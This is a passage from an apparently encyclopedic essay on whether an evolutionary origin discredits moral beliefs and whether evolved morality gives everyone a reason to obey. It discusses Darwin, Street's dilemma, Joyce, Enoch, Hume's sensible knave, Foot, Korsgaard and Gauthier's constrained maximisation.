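Biology can also discredit false claims used to support a moral view. The encyclopedia gives two examples. Genetics can refute the claims about race that racists rely on, and common descent undermines the argument that humans have a special dignity because God created them separately. People may still have other grounds for believing in human dignity.

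Facts about how hostility to outsiders evolved can have practical uses. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Rachell Powell argue that people evolved to become hostile to other groups quickly when there are signs of danger, such as disease or competition for food, rather than to be hostile all the time. If they are right, people who want strangers to be treated as equals should try to make everyone feel safe, and should be suspicious of their own dislike of foreigners in hard times. A demagogue could use the same theory to work out which fears to stir up.

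## Whether an evolutionary origin discredits moral beliefs

If people have reason to distrust their dislike of foreigners because it evolved, they may have the same reason to distrust their kindness, which also evolved. Darwin argued that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once it became about as intelligent as a human being, but that its conscience need not resemble ours. He thought that if people were reared under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

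The writer Frances Power Cobbe feared that human virtue would end if people accepted Darwin's theory. Darwin replied that he hoped few people held their belief in virtue "on so weak a tenure". The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would want a milder solution to overpopulation. Darwin answered that many human societies had killed baby girls, so he doubted that intelligent bees would be any milder. Sidgwick's remark suggests that a bee could work out that the killing was wrong although its instincts approved of it. Darwin's answer was about what the bees would do, so it didn't settle whether they would be mistaken.

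### The "five fingers" exchange

Dawkins faced a similar question on 21 October 2008, when Justin Brierley of Premier Christian Radio interviewed him after his Oxford debate with the Christian mathematician John Lennox. *The John Lennox - Richard Dawkins Debate* (Brierley, 2008) gives the fullest wording of their exchange. Brierley argued that people who make value judgements step outside the evolutionary process and have nothing to stand on. Dawkins replied, "My value judgement itself could come from my evolutionary past." Brierley said this made it as random, in a sense, as any other product of evolution. Dawkins said that one could say that, but that it did not make anything supernatural more probable. Brierley then suggested that Dawkins's belief that rape is wrong was "as arbitrary as the fact that we've evolved five fingers rather than six". Dawkins answered, "You could say that, yeah."

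Brierley accepts that Dawkins thinks rape is wrong, and that the admission was "a bit of a mumbled" one, but he thinks this admission commits Dawkins to the view that there is no moral fact behind the belief. When he retold the story to the interviewer Emily Parker, he changed "arbitrary" to "random" and said Dawkins had admitted that there was no real right or wrong in the world. Dawkins does not say that in the exchange Brierley published.

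The atheist writer Richard Carrier thinks Dawkins was talking about causes. Humans might have evolved to reproduce by releasing spores into the air, and would then have had no concept of rape. That they did not is an accident of history, but an accident can have factual results, just as someone who wins a lottery by luck has still won it.

Carrier is right about lotteries, and his reading fits Dawkins's first answer, which was about where the judgement came from. But he also says Dawkins thinks the wrongness of rape is a fact, and Dawkins did not say that. Brierley had asked what Dawkins's judgement rested on, and Dawkins explained its origin and then changed the subject to God. Ten days earlier, a review by Skeptic Ink (2008) had made the same complaint about *The God Delusion*. It granted that the book's causal account was probably largely true, but objected that Dawkins never explained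 whether moral beliefs are true, what would make them true, or what grounds anyone has for holding them.

Dawkins had sounded more definite in *River Out of Eden*, where he wrote that the universe looks just as we should expect if there is "no design, no purpose, no evil and no good". Christian writers often quote this against him. The atheist Jeffery Jay Lowder argues in The Secular Frontier's *Richard Dawkins and Moral Realism* that Dawkins gave no good reason to include good and evil in the list. DNA neither knows nor cares about anyone's pain, as Dawkins says, but that would be true whether or not pain is objectively bad.

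An accidental origin is not enough to discredit a belief. A woman who grew up in France may believe Paris is the capital of France only because of where she went to school, and she would still be right. But her teachers taught it because it was true, and she can look it up. A moral belief is more open to doubt if the process that produced it had no connection with the truth and nobody can check whether the belief is true.

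### Realism and error theory

How far an evolutionary origin discredits moral beliefs depends on what sort of truth morality is supposed to have. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. The American philosopher Sharon Street illustrates it with Hitler in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). His depravity depended partly on his own attitudes, because he would not have been depraved if he had valued peace and human rights. But realists think that, given what he did value, he would have been depraved even if everyone on earth had come to admire him after careful reflection.

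Error theorists agree with realists that people claim this kind of objective authority for their moral judgements, but think that nothing has it. The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie defended this view in 1977. People who accused their neighbours of witchcraft were all mistaken because there are no witches, and error theorists think people who call an act wrong are mistaken in a similar way.

Many philosophers accept neither view. Some follow Hume in thinking that morality depends on human feelings. Others think a moral claim is true if people would accept it after making their values consistent. Street counts both groups as antirealists. They can still say that individuals make moral mistakes, because someone may overlook something he would object to if he thought harder. But they don't think everyone could be mistaken after thinking as hard and as well as possible.

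### The argument in steps

A debunking argument claims that a belief loses its support once we know that its cause has nothing to do with its truth. Applied to morality, it goes roughly like this:

1. Natural selection shaped the leanings behind people's moral beliefs.
2. It favoured those leanings because they led people to act in ways that left more descendants, and they would have done so whether or not any moral belief was true.
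3. People who learn that a belief comes from a process unconnected with its truth, and who have no other support for it, should stop trusting it.
4. Therefore people should stop trusting their moral beliefs.

Most of the dispute is about step 2. Suppose our ancestors evolved to recognise leopards. Those who saw leopards that were not there wasted time running away, and those who missed real ones got eaten, so the ability was useful because it produced true beliefs. Now suppose they also evolved to think that they ought to feed their children. Parents who thought so fed their children, and the children survived. The children would have survived even if there were no moral duties, as long as their parents believed there were.

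The best-known versions of the argument reach different conclusions. Michael Ruse and Edward O. Wilson, in *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science* (1986), used imaginary aliens much as Darwin had used bees. They described intelligent creatures whose moral rules included cannibalism and incest, and concluded that no moral principles exist outside the nature of a particular species. Ruse has compared morality to the messages that bereaved parents thought they received from dead soldiers at séances after the First World War. Once we understand why the parents heard their sons, we don't need to suppose that the sons were speaking. Sommers, in *An Interview with Michael Ruse*, also presents the choice as one between moral facts that people discover and a psychology that evolved in them.

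Ruse and Wilson's conclusion is too strong for their premises. Explaining away the voices leaves the parents without evidence that their sons survived death, but it does not show that the sons didn't survive. The philosopher Richard Joyce is more careful in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006). He imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. Suppose you discover that somebody slipped you this pill, and that it's the only reason you hold the belief. Napoleon may well have lost, but you should not be confident of it until you find evidence. Joyce thinks people who learn how their moral beliefs evolved are in the same position.

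Street thinks the argument shows that if moral truths are as realists describe them, people's beliefs about them are probably mostly wrong. She finds that implausible, so she rejects realism rather than the beliefs.

In step 1, Street claims that selection acted on a simple tendency to feel that one thing "calls for" another, such as a bird's urge to feed its chicks, rather than directly on moral beliefs. She says that reflective judgements grew out of these urges and loosely follow them. As evidence, she lists judgements that people make almost everywhere, including that we owe more to our own children than to strangers and that a good turn deserves another. She contrasts them with their opposites, such as that a good turn deserves an injury or that altruists deserve punishment, which people could in principle believe but tend not to. Curry's survey of 60 societies fits this pattern well.

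If people inherit mainly a readiness to learn local rules, that helps the realist less than it might seem. A custom that spread because it helped a group hold together or defeat its neighbours did not spread because it was true. Step 1 is weakest for beliefs that people reached by thinking, often against local custom, such as the belief that slavery is wrong.

### Street's dilemma

Street asks realists how natural selection's influence on our values relates to moral truth. If they answer that the two are unrelated, she says, then trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would get there only by luck.

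If selection shaped moral beliefs without regard to their truth, people would need luck to end up with mostly true ones. Suppose morality consisted of ten separate yes-or-no questions, and people had an even chance of answering each correctly. The chance of getting all ten right would be 1 in 1,024, and the chance of getting at least eight right would be 56 in 1,024, or about 5 per cent. Real moral questions are not so neat, and the even chances are an assumption, but this is roughly the coincidence that Street finds too convenient.

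Realists may reply that people can reason about their values and correct them. Street agrees that reflection has greatly changed what people believe, but she points out that anyone who criticises one value has to rely on others. Someone may stop favouring her own countrymen because she thinks suffering matters wherever it occurs, or that similar cases deserve similar treatment, but selection may have influenced those beliefs too. If all of a person's starting points are suspect, making them consistent will not make them true. The realists' reply would work only if selection had not shaped some of those starting points.

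The other possible answer is that selection favoured people who could grasp moral truths. The British philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that humans were selected for responding to reasons, as cheetahs were for speed and giraffes for long necks. Steven Pinker mentioned a similar idea at an event with Dawkins, transcribed as *Is Science Killing The Soul*. He compared right and wrong to numbers, which many mathematicians believe they discover rather than invent, and said that many moral philosophers think our moral sense evolved to mesh with moral truths in the same way. He also gave an alternative, much closer to Ruse and Wilson's view, that the moral sense works only if we believe in an external right and wrong, whether or not there is one.

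Street calls Parfit's idea the tracking account and objects that, as a scientific hypothesis, it is worse than a rival. On the rival account, a moral judgement works somewhat like the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove, linking a situation to a response that tended to help the animal reproduce. For example, someone who has received a favour feels that she ought to return it and does so, and the partnership continues. This explains her feeling without mentioning a moral truth, so it needs fewer assumptions. It is also clearer, since nobody has explained how detecting a moral truth, as distinct from behaving usefully, would have helped anyone survive. And it explains more, because it covers feelings that most realists consider misguided, such as the urge to drive strangers away, which defenders of the tracking account have to treat as exceptions.

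This is the strongest part of Street's case, though not everyone accepts it. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to tracking are flawed and that realists can therefore resist the dilemma. Tracking is most plausible if moral truths are ordinary facts that mattered to our ancestors. If a fair division is one that nobody could improve on by finding another partner, then hunters who misjudged fairness lost their partners, and judging it accurately was an advantage. But our sense of fairness doesn't match that definition very well, as the example of the man with the only canoe showed, and Street would ask why we chose that definition over others. If we chose it because it fits our evolved feelings, our account of fairness still depends on those feelings.

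### Linking survival to value

Several realists have looked for a position between the two answers. They accept that selection did not track moral truth, but argue that a third factor connects our moral beliefs to that truth, so a match between them would not be a coincidence. In 2010 the Israeli philosopher David Enoch proposed that this factor is survival, or something close to it. Selection pushed people towards beliefs that helped them survive. If survival is usually at least somewhat good, their beliefs about what is good will tend to be right, even though the beliefs and the truth did not cause each other. In the calculation above, this replaces ten coincidences with one. Enoch accepts that a little luck remains, and that this counts somewhat against realism.

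The American philosopher Erik Wielenberg made a similar proposal about rights, also in 2010. He suggests that creatures have rights because they have certain mental powers, such as the ability to reason. Nobody can believe that she has rights without having those powers, so on his view anyone who believes she has rights is correct, whatever caused the belief.

Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, considers two cases. If pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, then what people value will often be good, because selection made them enjoy and value the things that helped their ancestors reproduce. If pleasure and pain don't matter in this way, then selection has misled us badly, and realists should accept that. He concludes that in neither case does the dilemma add to the worries realists already had. He acknowledges those worries at the outset, saying that being a moral realist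 takes "steady epistemic nerves".

Street replied in 2008 that arguments of this type beg the question, because they start from a moral claim, that survival or pleasure is good, when the dispute is about whether we can trust moral claims. Someone who had taken Joyce's pill, which makes people believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, could similarly reason that Napoleon did lose there, so the pill is a reliable source on the subject. One of Darwin's bees could argue that the good of the hive is what matters, that killing brothers serves it, and that selection made bees approve of killing brothers, so bees are good judges of right and wrong. The bee and realists who think that a brother's life matters would each say that the other had started from the wrong premise.

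Enoch succeeds in showing that realists can explain, using things they already believe, why their moral beliefs match the truth. He can fairly answer that this was his aim, and that he was not trying to convert a sceptic. But the bee can explain equally well why she is right, so having such an explanation is no sign that one's beliefs are true.

Street argues that pain is no exception, even though it is hard to doubt that pain is bad. If "pain" means a sensation together with the sufferer's strong wish to be rid of it, then its badness depends on an attitude, as antirealists think. If it means the bare sensation, realists have to explain why selection led us to dislike exactly those sensations that are bad in themselves. On the antirealist reading, Harris can still claim that suffering is bad for the sufferer because of how the sufferer feels about it, but he needs a further reason why other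 people should care.

### Eyesight and arithmetic

The complaint about circular reasoning can also cause trouble for those who make it. Nobody can show that eyesight is reliable without using eyesight, because biologists learned how the eye evolved by looking. In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* (2014), the philosopher Katia Vavova asks which standard the debunker is applying. If we must set aside a whole class of beliefs until we can vindicate it from outside, we will lose our beliefs about the physical world along with our moral beliefs, and evolution plays no special role in the argument. If instead we should give up a belief when we have good reason to think we are mistaken, the debunker has to supply that reason. But somebody who has set aside every moral belief has no idea what the moral truth is like, so they cannot tell whether selection led us towards it or away from it.

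This damages Street's claim that our beliefs are *probably* wrong, because the 5 per cent figure depends on even chances that were assumed without justification. It does less damage to Joyce, who needs only the weaker claim that we have no reason to think our beliefs are right. He can also point out that any sensible account of why people see leopards has to mention leopards, whereas an account of why people believe in duties need not mention duties.

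Joyce had argued that arithmetic, unlike morality, must have been useful because it was true. Justin Clarke-Doane, a philosopher of mathematics, challenged this in *Morality and Mathematics* (2012). Suppose a woman sees one lion go behind a bush and another go behind a tree. If she believes that one and one make two, she stays away, and if she believes that they make nothing, she walks over and dies. Clarke-Doane replies that the first belief saves her because there is a lion behind the bush and another behind the tree, a fact we can state without numbers. Whether numbers also exist makes no difference to her survival. So anyone who rejects moral realism on evolutionary grounds should be equally doubtful about mathematical realism, which many debunkers would like to keep.

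That is a serious problem for debunkers who are realists about numbers, but others can give up realism about both numbers and morality. Arithmetic still seems less likely than morality to vary with how a species evolved, which is what interested Darwin. We can easily imagine intelligent bees with different morals, but it's hard to see how they would manage with a different arithmetic.

In later work Clarke-Doane argued that it matters whether we could easily have believed something else. If selection was almost bound to give creatures like our ancestors the moral beliefs they had, an evolutionary explanation makes those beliefs look more secure. Human ancestors were never close to living in hives, so Darwin's example shows only that our morals could have been different if almost everything else had been. The differences between existing societies, such as those over accidents and revenge,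 are more worrying, because feelings that vary this much are easier to debunk than the belief that parents should look after their children.

### The point of view of the universe

Peter Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek accept that selection discredits many moral beliefs, but argue that it does not discredit one important belief. In *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* (2012), they defend Sidgwick's principle that one person's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view of the universe". Natural selection should have worked against acting on this principle, since parents who did as much for strangers' children as for their own would have left fewer descendants. Singer and de Lazari-Radek conclude that people grasp the principle by reasoning. Selection favoured reasoning because it was useful in other ways, and the same ability lets people do physics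 that would not have helped their ancestors.

If they are right, step 1 is false for this belief, and reflection can start from a belief that selection did not produce. The result would also strongly favour some moral codes over others. The belief that we owe most to our own children has an obvious evolutionary explanation, so family loyalty would need a defence in terms of the general good, while impartial benevolence would not be discredited.

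There are three difficulties with this defence of impartiality. Baumard and his colleagues think that selection built a disposition to treat partners impartially. Extending that to everybody would not take much reasoning, so part of the principle may have an evolutionary history. Guy Kahane objected in 2014 that the principle doesn't tell us what a person's good consists of. If we add that it includes pleasure, health or staying alive, we rely on beliefs that selection explains as easily as any. Finally, a belief may have no evolutionary advantage and still be false. The Shakers, an American Christian sect, believed in celibacy for everyone, which selection certainly did not favour. Singer and de Lazari-Radek partly allow for this by also requiring careful reflection and agreement among other careful thinkers, but careful thinkers have not agreed about impartiality.

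Their argument is more convincing when it compares two conflicting beliefs. If we can easily explain one of them by its advantages to our ancestors, that is some reason to rely more on the other. Vavova likewise thinks that limited debunking, which keeps some moral beliefs in order to test others, is more promising than debunking them all at once. Greene's case against the feeling about the footbridge and Buchanan and Powell's warning about dislike of foreigners in hard times are both arguments of this kind.

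### Which views of morality survive

The argument most threatens realists who believe in moral truths that exist outside nature and cause nothing. They cannot use the tracking account, because a truth that has no effects could not have helped anyone to survive. A third factor lets them consistently keep believing in such truths, but they cannot show an outsider that their beliefs match the truths any better than the bee's do. The argument is less of a threat to realists who identify moral truths with ordinary facts, for example about well-being or cooperation, provided they can explain why those are the facts that matter. It does not threaten error theorists, but it does not prove them right either, since having no good evidence for moral truths is different from knowing that there are none.

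An evolutionary origin is least threatening to people who think that morality depends on what human beings care about. On their view, evolution helps explain why we care about these things, and our deepest values are true because we hold them, whatever caused us to do so. Street takes a view of this sort. Its drawback is that its adherents cannot say Darwin's bees are wrong to kill their brothers if the bees would still approve of it after full reflection. They can say only that they would try to stop it.

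The threat to everyday moral practice is much smaller. People who lose their grounds for believing that cruelty is wrong don't gain grounds for believing that it is right, or that they are morally entitled to it. They still dislike cruelty, have to live with one another, and can argue from values they share. Ruse, who denies that morality has any objective foundation, writes in The New Atlantis that this does not mean that "anything goes". On his view, a man who robs his friends is breaking rules that he and they both feel bound by, and he will face anger and probably feel guilty.

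Ruse and Wilson think that morality works partly because people take it to be objective. If so, people who stopped believing this might behave a little worse, especially when keeping a promise was inconvenient and nobody would know. Ruse replies that the feeling of objectivity is too strong for philosophy to shift. He often cites Hume, whose sceptical doubts went away when he dined and played backgammon with his friends. Ruse may be right about most people most of the time, but his reply is a psychological prediction that nobody has tested very thoroughly.

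## Whether evolved morality gives everyone a reason to obey

Ruse's man who robs his friends will probably feel guilty, but a person can feel bound by a rule without being bound by it. Philosophers who make this point argue that an instinct can motivate people without obliging them to act. A night nurse who hears a patient's bell may feel some pity and a much stronger urge to go on dozing. If her strongest urge determined what she was obliged to do, she would be obliged to keep dozing. When we think she ought to get up, we are judging between her urges by something other than their strength.

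Dawkins never claims that having an urge obliges anyone to act on it, so the objection doesn't refute him. It matters more to people who want to base a moral code on evolved feelings, because they need to explain why someone who lacks those feelings, or has them only weakly, should obey the code.

### The sensible knave

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume described a "sensible knave" who accepts that no society could last without respect for property and that honesty is usually the best policy. But he thinks the wisest man "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions". He returns a lost wallet only if somebody saw him pick it up. His occasional thefts are too small to damage society.

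Hume admitted that it would be difficult to find an answer that satisfied such a man. If the thought of villainy does not repel him, he has "lost a considerable motive to virtue", and Hume expected him to behave accordingly. Hume could reply that honest people have peace of mind and can look back on their conduct with satisfaction, which is worth more than the "toys and gewgaws" that knaves get by cheating. The only other reason he gave was that knaves tend to get caught, because they mean to cheat moderately and secretly, but then give in to a strong temptation and lose everybody's trust.

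The second consideration depends on how likely exposure is and how much the knave would lose by it. Suppose, as before, that keeping someone else's property gains 1 and exposure loses 10. A knave who steals only when the risk is one in a hundred will get away with it 99 times, on average, before he is caught. He will be far ahead, and exposure would have to lose him about a hundred times what each theft gains to cancel his profit. Greedy and overconfident people misjudge the risk, so Hume's warning is good advice for most would-be knaves. A sensible knave would follow it by choosing his occasions more carefully.

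Hume's appeal to peace of mind doesn't answer the knave he was worried about either, because it works only on people who would despise themselves for stealing, and they already have a reason not to steal. Evolution helps to explain why Hume's answer satisfies most people, but it adds nothing to that answer. It may even encourage the knave to ignore his slight unease on the empty platform, if that unease is left over from a world in which somebody was usually watching. But the fact that guilt no longer serves his genes is a reason to ignore it only if he is trying to serve his genes, and he is no more likely to be doing that than the couple on the pill.

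### Reasons that don't depend on what people want

In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (Foot, 1972), Philippa Foot imagines that we tell a man he should take a certain train because we think he is going home. If we learn that he is going somewhere else, we take it back. Kant called this kind of advice a hypothetical imperative because it depends on the person's purposes or interests. A categorical imperative presents an act as necessary whatever the person's purposes are. When we tell the knave that he should not keep the wallet, we don't take it back on learning that he wants the money and that nobody saw him.

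Kant thought that reason itself issued such commands to every rational being. *Gewirth versus Kant on Kant's Maxim of Reason* quotes his rule that we must treat humanity "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". The knave breaks this rule by treating the wallet's owner merely as a source of cash.

A categorical rule can have exceptions, so Dawkins does not avoid the problem by denying that morals have to be absolute. "Do whatever causes least suffering" is categorical if it is meant to apply even to people who don't mind other people's suffering. The knave can ask why he should obey that rule, just as he can ask why he should never steal.

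Richard Joyce argues that moral judgements, by their nature, imply that everyone has a reason to obey moral rules. He distinguishes having a reason to obey a rule from merely being subject to it, using the example of a man forced to fight as a gladiator. The rules of the arena forbid throwing sand in an opponent's eyes, and they apply to him even though he never wanted to be a gladiator. But if throwing sand would save his life and nobody would punish him, he has no reason to obey, so the rules have no real authority over him. Joyce thinks that when we call a murder wrong, we mean both that the rule against it applies to the murderer and that he had a reason to obey it, whatever he wanted.

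Joyce also suggests how this way of thinking might have evolved. A person who keeps promises because it usually pays will sometimes give in to an immediate gain. Someone who thinks breaking a promise is out of the question won't weigh it up, and will keep more partners. Selection could therefore have favoured belief in moral authority whether or not there is any. Joyce thinks there is none, which makes him an error theorist. *The evolution of morality*, a chapter of Neil Levy's *What Makes Us Moral?* (2004), proposes a different origin. People who wanted others to trust them were more convincing if they believed in their own selflessness, and to believe in it they needed the idea of real selflessness. They could then use that idea to criticise themselves. Both accounts are plausible, but there is little direct evidence for either.

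Some people may not make the claim Joyce describes. People in seven societies condemned distant wrongs less, which is some evidence against him, but they might still think that a thief in their own village had a reason not to steal, whether or not he cared.

### Stepping back from an impulse

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard defends a version of Kant's view in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She thinks other animals act on whichever impulse prevails, whereas humans can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. Neither the impulse's strength nor its origin settles that question. Even if selection had given people moral instincts so strong that disobeying them was agony, someone who had to make a great sacrifice could still wonder whether it would be better to be cured of them. The same argument counts against the view that evolution has discredited kindness,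 because a woman who learns why her ancestors felt pity must still decide whether to help the person in front of her.

Korsgaard then argues that the decision binds people to morality. People find reasons in how they see themselves, for example as a mother, a teacher or a friend. They can give up any of those roles, but not their need for reasons, which is part of being human. She concludes that anyone who values anything must value their own humanity, and therefore other people's.

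The knave can follow most of this. He steps back from his greed and his guilt, considers both, and keeps the wallet. When Korsgaard argues that valuing his own humanity commits him to valuing everyone's, he replies that his matters to him and the owner's matters to the owner. She answers that reasons cannot be private in that way, any more than the meanings of words can, and that a person who shouts at him to stop gives him something he must respond to. He hears and understands the shout, but disputes that he has to count it as a reason.

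G. A. Cohen, replying to Korsgaard in the same book, described a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour and would lose his self-respect if he shrank from some hideous act. On Korsgaard's account, he seems obliged to do it. She accepted that he has a kind of obligation, but thought more reflection would lead him to give up the role. That may be true of many gangsters, but she hasn't shown that a man who thought hard enough would have to give it up.

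Alan Gewirth, whose objection to Richards appeared earlier, tried to show that consistency alone requires the knave to respect other people's rights. He argued, roughly, that everyone who acts needs freedom and well-being to do so, and must therefore claim a right to them. Since each person claims the right simply as someone who acts, he must grant it to everyone else who acts. But the knave can need his freedom and fight for it without claiming a right to it, because he does not have to think that anyone who takes it from him has done wrong.

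In his essay *Ethics without Biology* (1978), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel compares ethics to mathematics. A mathematician checks a proof by looking for mistakes in its steps, and learning how the brain evolved the ability to count would not show whether the proof was valid. Nagel thinks that ethics is likewise an inquiry with its own standards, by which people criticise and improve their conclusions, and that studying it as a biological trait has limited value. If he is right, a biologist can't overturn a sound moral argument by explaining how people came to be able to make it. But this better supports the claim that moral rules can be justified than the claim that everyone has a reason to obey them. An embezzler may accept that the rule against stealing is justified and still ask why he should follow it.

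Nagel has another argument that applies to the knave more directly. In *What Does It All Mean?* (1987), he imagines a man who is about to steal an umbrella as he leaves a restaurant in the rain, and a bystander who asks how he would like it if someone did that to him. Nagel says that the man would resent it, not just dislike it. He would think that the thief had a reason to leave the umbrella alone, so he must admit that he has the same reason now. This argument applies to most knaves, since resentment at unfair treatment seems to develop in children almost everywhere. A consistent knave would have to give up resentment altogether. If somebody stole his umbrella, he would be annoyed with himself for not watching it, but he would not blame the thief.

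### Foot's volunteers

Foot thinks that the search for a reason binding on everyone has failed, and that morality can do without one. She notes that the rules of etiquette also apply to people who don't care about them. Someone who receives an invitation written in the third person should reply in the third person, even if he thinks the custom is nonsense. Yet nobody thinks that these rules give someone with no interest in manners a reason to obey. So using "should" for moral rules doesn't show that they give everyone a reason to obey.

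Philippa Foot finds little other evidence that morality gives everyone a reason to obey it, except the strictness with which people teach it to children. People feel that they have to obey, but a person can also feel that he is falling when he is not moving. A man who rejects morality, she writes, "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". She thinks he need not be irrational either, because people act irrationally when they defeat their own purposes, and a wicked man may not be doing that.

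Kant thought that people who do not act from duty act for their own pleasure or happiness, so a morality of hypothetical imperatives seemed to him like organised selfishness. Foot replies that someone may simply want other people to be well. An honest man may want "to live openly and in good faith with his neighbors", which gives him a reason to be honest even when a particular lie would hurt nobody. His reasons depend on his desires, but those desires are not selfish. This fits well with Dawkins's account, in which selection gave people pity that is as real as desire. Foot compares moral people to volunteers. During the siege of Leningrad, only the devotion of their fellow citizens protected the inhabitants from the German army, and she notes that they were not troubled by the thought that this devotion might have been lacking.

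Foot can tell the knave that he is a villain and that his life may be worse for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), she still believed in 1972 that self-interest gives everyone reasons, whatever they want. A careless knave therefore has a reason to stop, but a careful one does not. Critics object that this leaves morality defenceless, since anyone who lacks the right concerns has no reason to acquire them. But a reason that the knave recognised and didn't care about would not stop him from taking the wallet either. If Foot is right, the critics can no longer tell him that he has overlooked something.

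Foot changed her mind about this twice. In 1959 she argued that everyone needs justice, as everyone needs sound limbs, because people who live together depend on one another's trust. She gave that up partly because of "tight corner" cases, in which a just act would be ruinous. In *Natural Goodness* (2001) and a later essay, she rejected the assumption that reasons come only from desires and interests. She cited a farm boy from the Sudetenland who let the Nazis execute him rather than serve in the SS. She thought it counted against a theory of rationality if it made his choice look irrational. On her late view, wickedness is a defect of the human will, much as blight is a defect in a plant, and the knave reasons badly even when he gets what he wants.

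Foot's view does not make evolution a moral guide, because she did not measure human goodness by survival or reproduction and accepted that people may choose to have no children. The knave will ask why he should care about being a good specimen of humanity. Foot would reply that he is again assuming that reasons have to start from what he cares about. He is, but she has not shown that this assumption is wrong.

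### Becoming someone who keeps agreements

The philosopher David Gauthier appeals to the knave's own interests. He accepts that one person's reason to act need not be a reason for everyone else. In *The Incompleat Egoist* (Gauthier, 1983), he says that burying nuclear waste in the Antarctic rather than in Allegheny County, around Pittsburgh, would improve his chances of survival and so give him a reason to choose the Antarctic. On the view he attributes to Moore and Nagel, his improved chances would give the same reason to anyone able to choose. Gauthier thinks they give a reason only to people whose own survival is at stake or who are related to the outcome in some other relevant way.

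He argues that egoism works when other people's behaviour is fixed, as prices are for a shopper, but fails when others base their choices on what they expect the egoist to do. In the food-sharing prisoner's dilemma described earlier, two egoists get 0 each, although both would have got 2 by sharing. A player who cheats a sharer gets 3, and the sharer gets −1.

Gauthier's answer in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is that a rational person would become a "constrained maximiser", who shares her food with people she expects to share, even if she will never meet them again, and keeps it when she meets anyone else. A straightforward maximiser, such as the knave, does whatever benefits him most at each meeting. If people could always tell which kind of person they were meeting, sharers would get 2 from every meeting with another sharer, and the knave would get 0 from everybody, because nobody would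 share with him. Unlike tit for tat, constrained maximisation does not depend on meeting the cheat again to punish him.

Real people can only partly tell whether others will share. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population and *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other and share. Let *q* be the chance that one of them mistakes a knave for a sharer and gets cheated. On average, a constrained maximiser then gets 2*pr* − *q*(1 − *r*) from each meeting and a knave gets 3*qr*. Constrained maximisers do better if *p*/*q* is greater than 1 + 1/(2*r*). This means *p* must be more than twice *q* if half the population are constrained maximisers, and more than six times *q* if only a tenth are.

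| Constrained maximisers in the population | Good judges of character (*p* = 0.8, *q* = 0.2) | Poor judges (*p* = 0.6, *q* = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Constrained −0.02, knave 0.06 | Constrained −0.24, knave 0.12 |
| 50% | Constrained 0.70, knave 0.30 | Constrained 0.40, knave 0.60 |
| 90% | Constrained 1.42, knave 0.54 | Constrained 1.04, knave 1.08 |

Gauthier's argument therefore depends on how well people can read one another's character. There is some evidence that they can do this. In experiments by Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, students talked in small groups for up to half an hour and then played a prisoner's dilemma in private. Players whom others expected to cheat were about twice as likely to cheat as the average player. But these students were not practised deceivers. A knave who can fake sincerity can get the benefits of a good character without having one,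 and the better he is at it, the less reason Gauthier can give him to change.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that the reasoning works only for a single actor who joins a population of people who follow simple rules instead of choosing rationally, because *r* is then fixed. If everyone is choosing what sort of person to be, each has to guess what the others will choose, and nobody gains by being the only constrained maximiser.

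Gauthier also needs a step from having a good disposition to acting on it. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh summarises Gauthier's view as the claim that it is rational to acquire the disposition for its benefits, and then rational to act on it. Derek Parfit doubted that the second part follows from the first. He imagined a robber who threatens to hurt a man's children unless he opens the safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a while, so threats no longer work on him. It was rational to take the drug, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. The knave could likewise agree that he should become trustworthy, and still think it foolish to share once the other player has shared. In 2013 Gauthier stopped describing cooperators as people who hold back from pursuing their own greatest advantage.

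Even where the argument succeeds, it covers only part of morality. It gives the knave a reason to keep agreements with people who have something to offer him, but he has no agreement with the owner of the wallet. Gauthier accepted that animals and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit, although most people think cruelty to them is among the worst wrongs.

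### Whether morality needs such reasons

A third group of philosophers think that asking for inescapable reasons is a mistake. The Victorian philosopher F. H. Bradley thought that anyone who asks what morality is good for misunderstands it. In a passage quoted in *F. H. Bradley on ‘Why should I be moral?’*, he writes of morality, "Degrade her, and she disappears". If Gauthier persuaded the knave, the knave would keep his word because it benefited him, and would still be missing what honest people care about.

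Kantian reasons might also be the wrong thing to look for. In his teaching notes on Foot's "Morality As A System of Hypothetical Imperatives", Hauptli (2013) quotes the philosopher Alan Goldman, who thought his wife and children would be repelled if he provided for them mainly because it was the rational thing to do. Hauptli also quotes Kurt Baier's objection that Kantian principles, unlike happiness, invite the question "Why go for that?" Someone who wants to act only on principles fit for everyone probably has to explain why.

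Levy thinks that Joyce and Ruse hold morality to the wrong standard. If God exists, his existence doesn't depend on what anyone believes, but moral facts may depend partly on shared human responses, as colours do. Roses are red because they look red to nearly everyone in normal light, so someone who calls them green is mistaken. Similarly, torture is wrong because nearly everyone who understands the suffering it causes reacts with horror, so someone who sees nothing wrong with it is mistaken.

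Joyce would answer that if people suppose moral rules give everyone a reason to obey, rules that give reasons only to those who care are not quite what people meant by morality. Calling them morality would change the subject, like defending belief in witches by pointing to women who gather herbs and unsettle their neighbours. How much a thing can differ from what people believed about it and still deserve the name is partly a matter of choice. Joyce has since allowed that the ordinary idea of morality may be too vague to settle the question.

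For most purposes, people don't need to settle whether evolved morality gives everyone a reason to obey. Without categorical reasons, they can still judge that the knave acted wrongly, warn others about him, refuse to deal with him and send him to prison. But they must give up the belief that they could argue him out of his knavery if he were thinking clearly. Many religious believers think that only God could supply categorical reasons.

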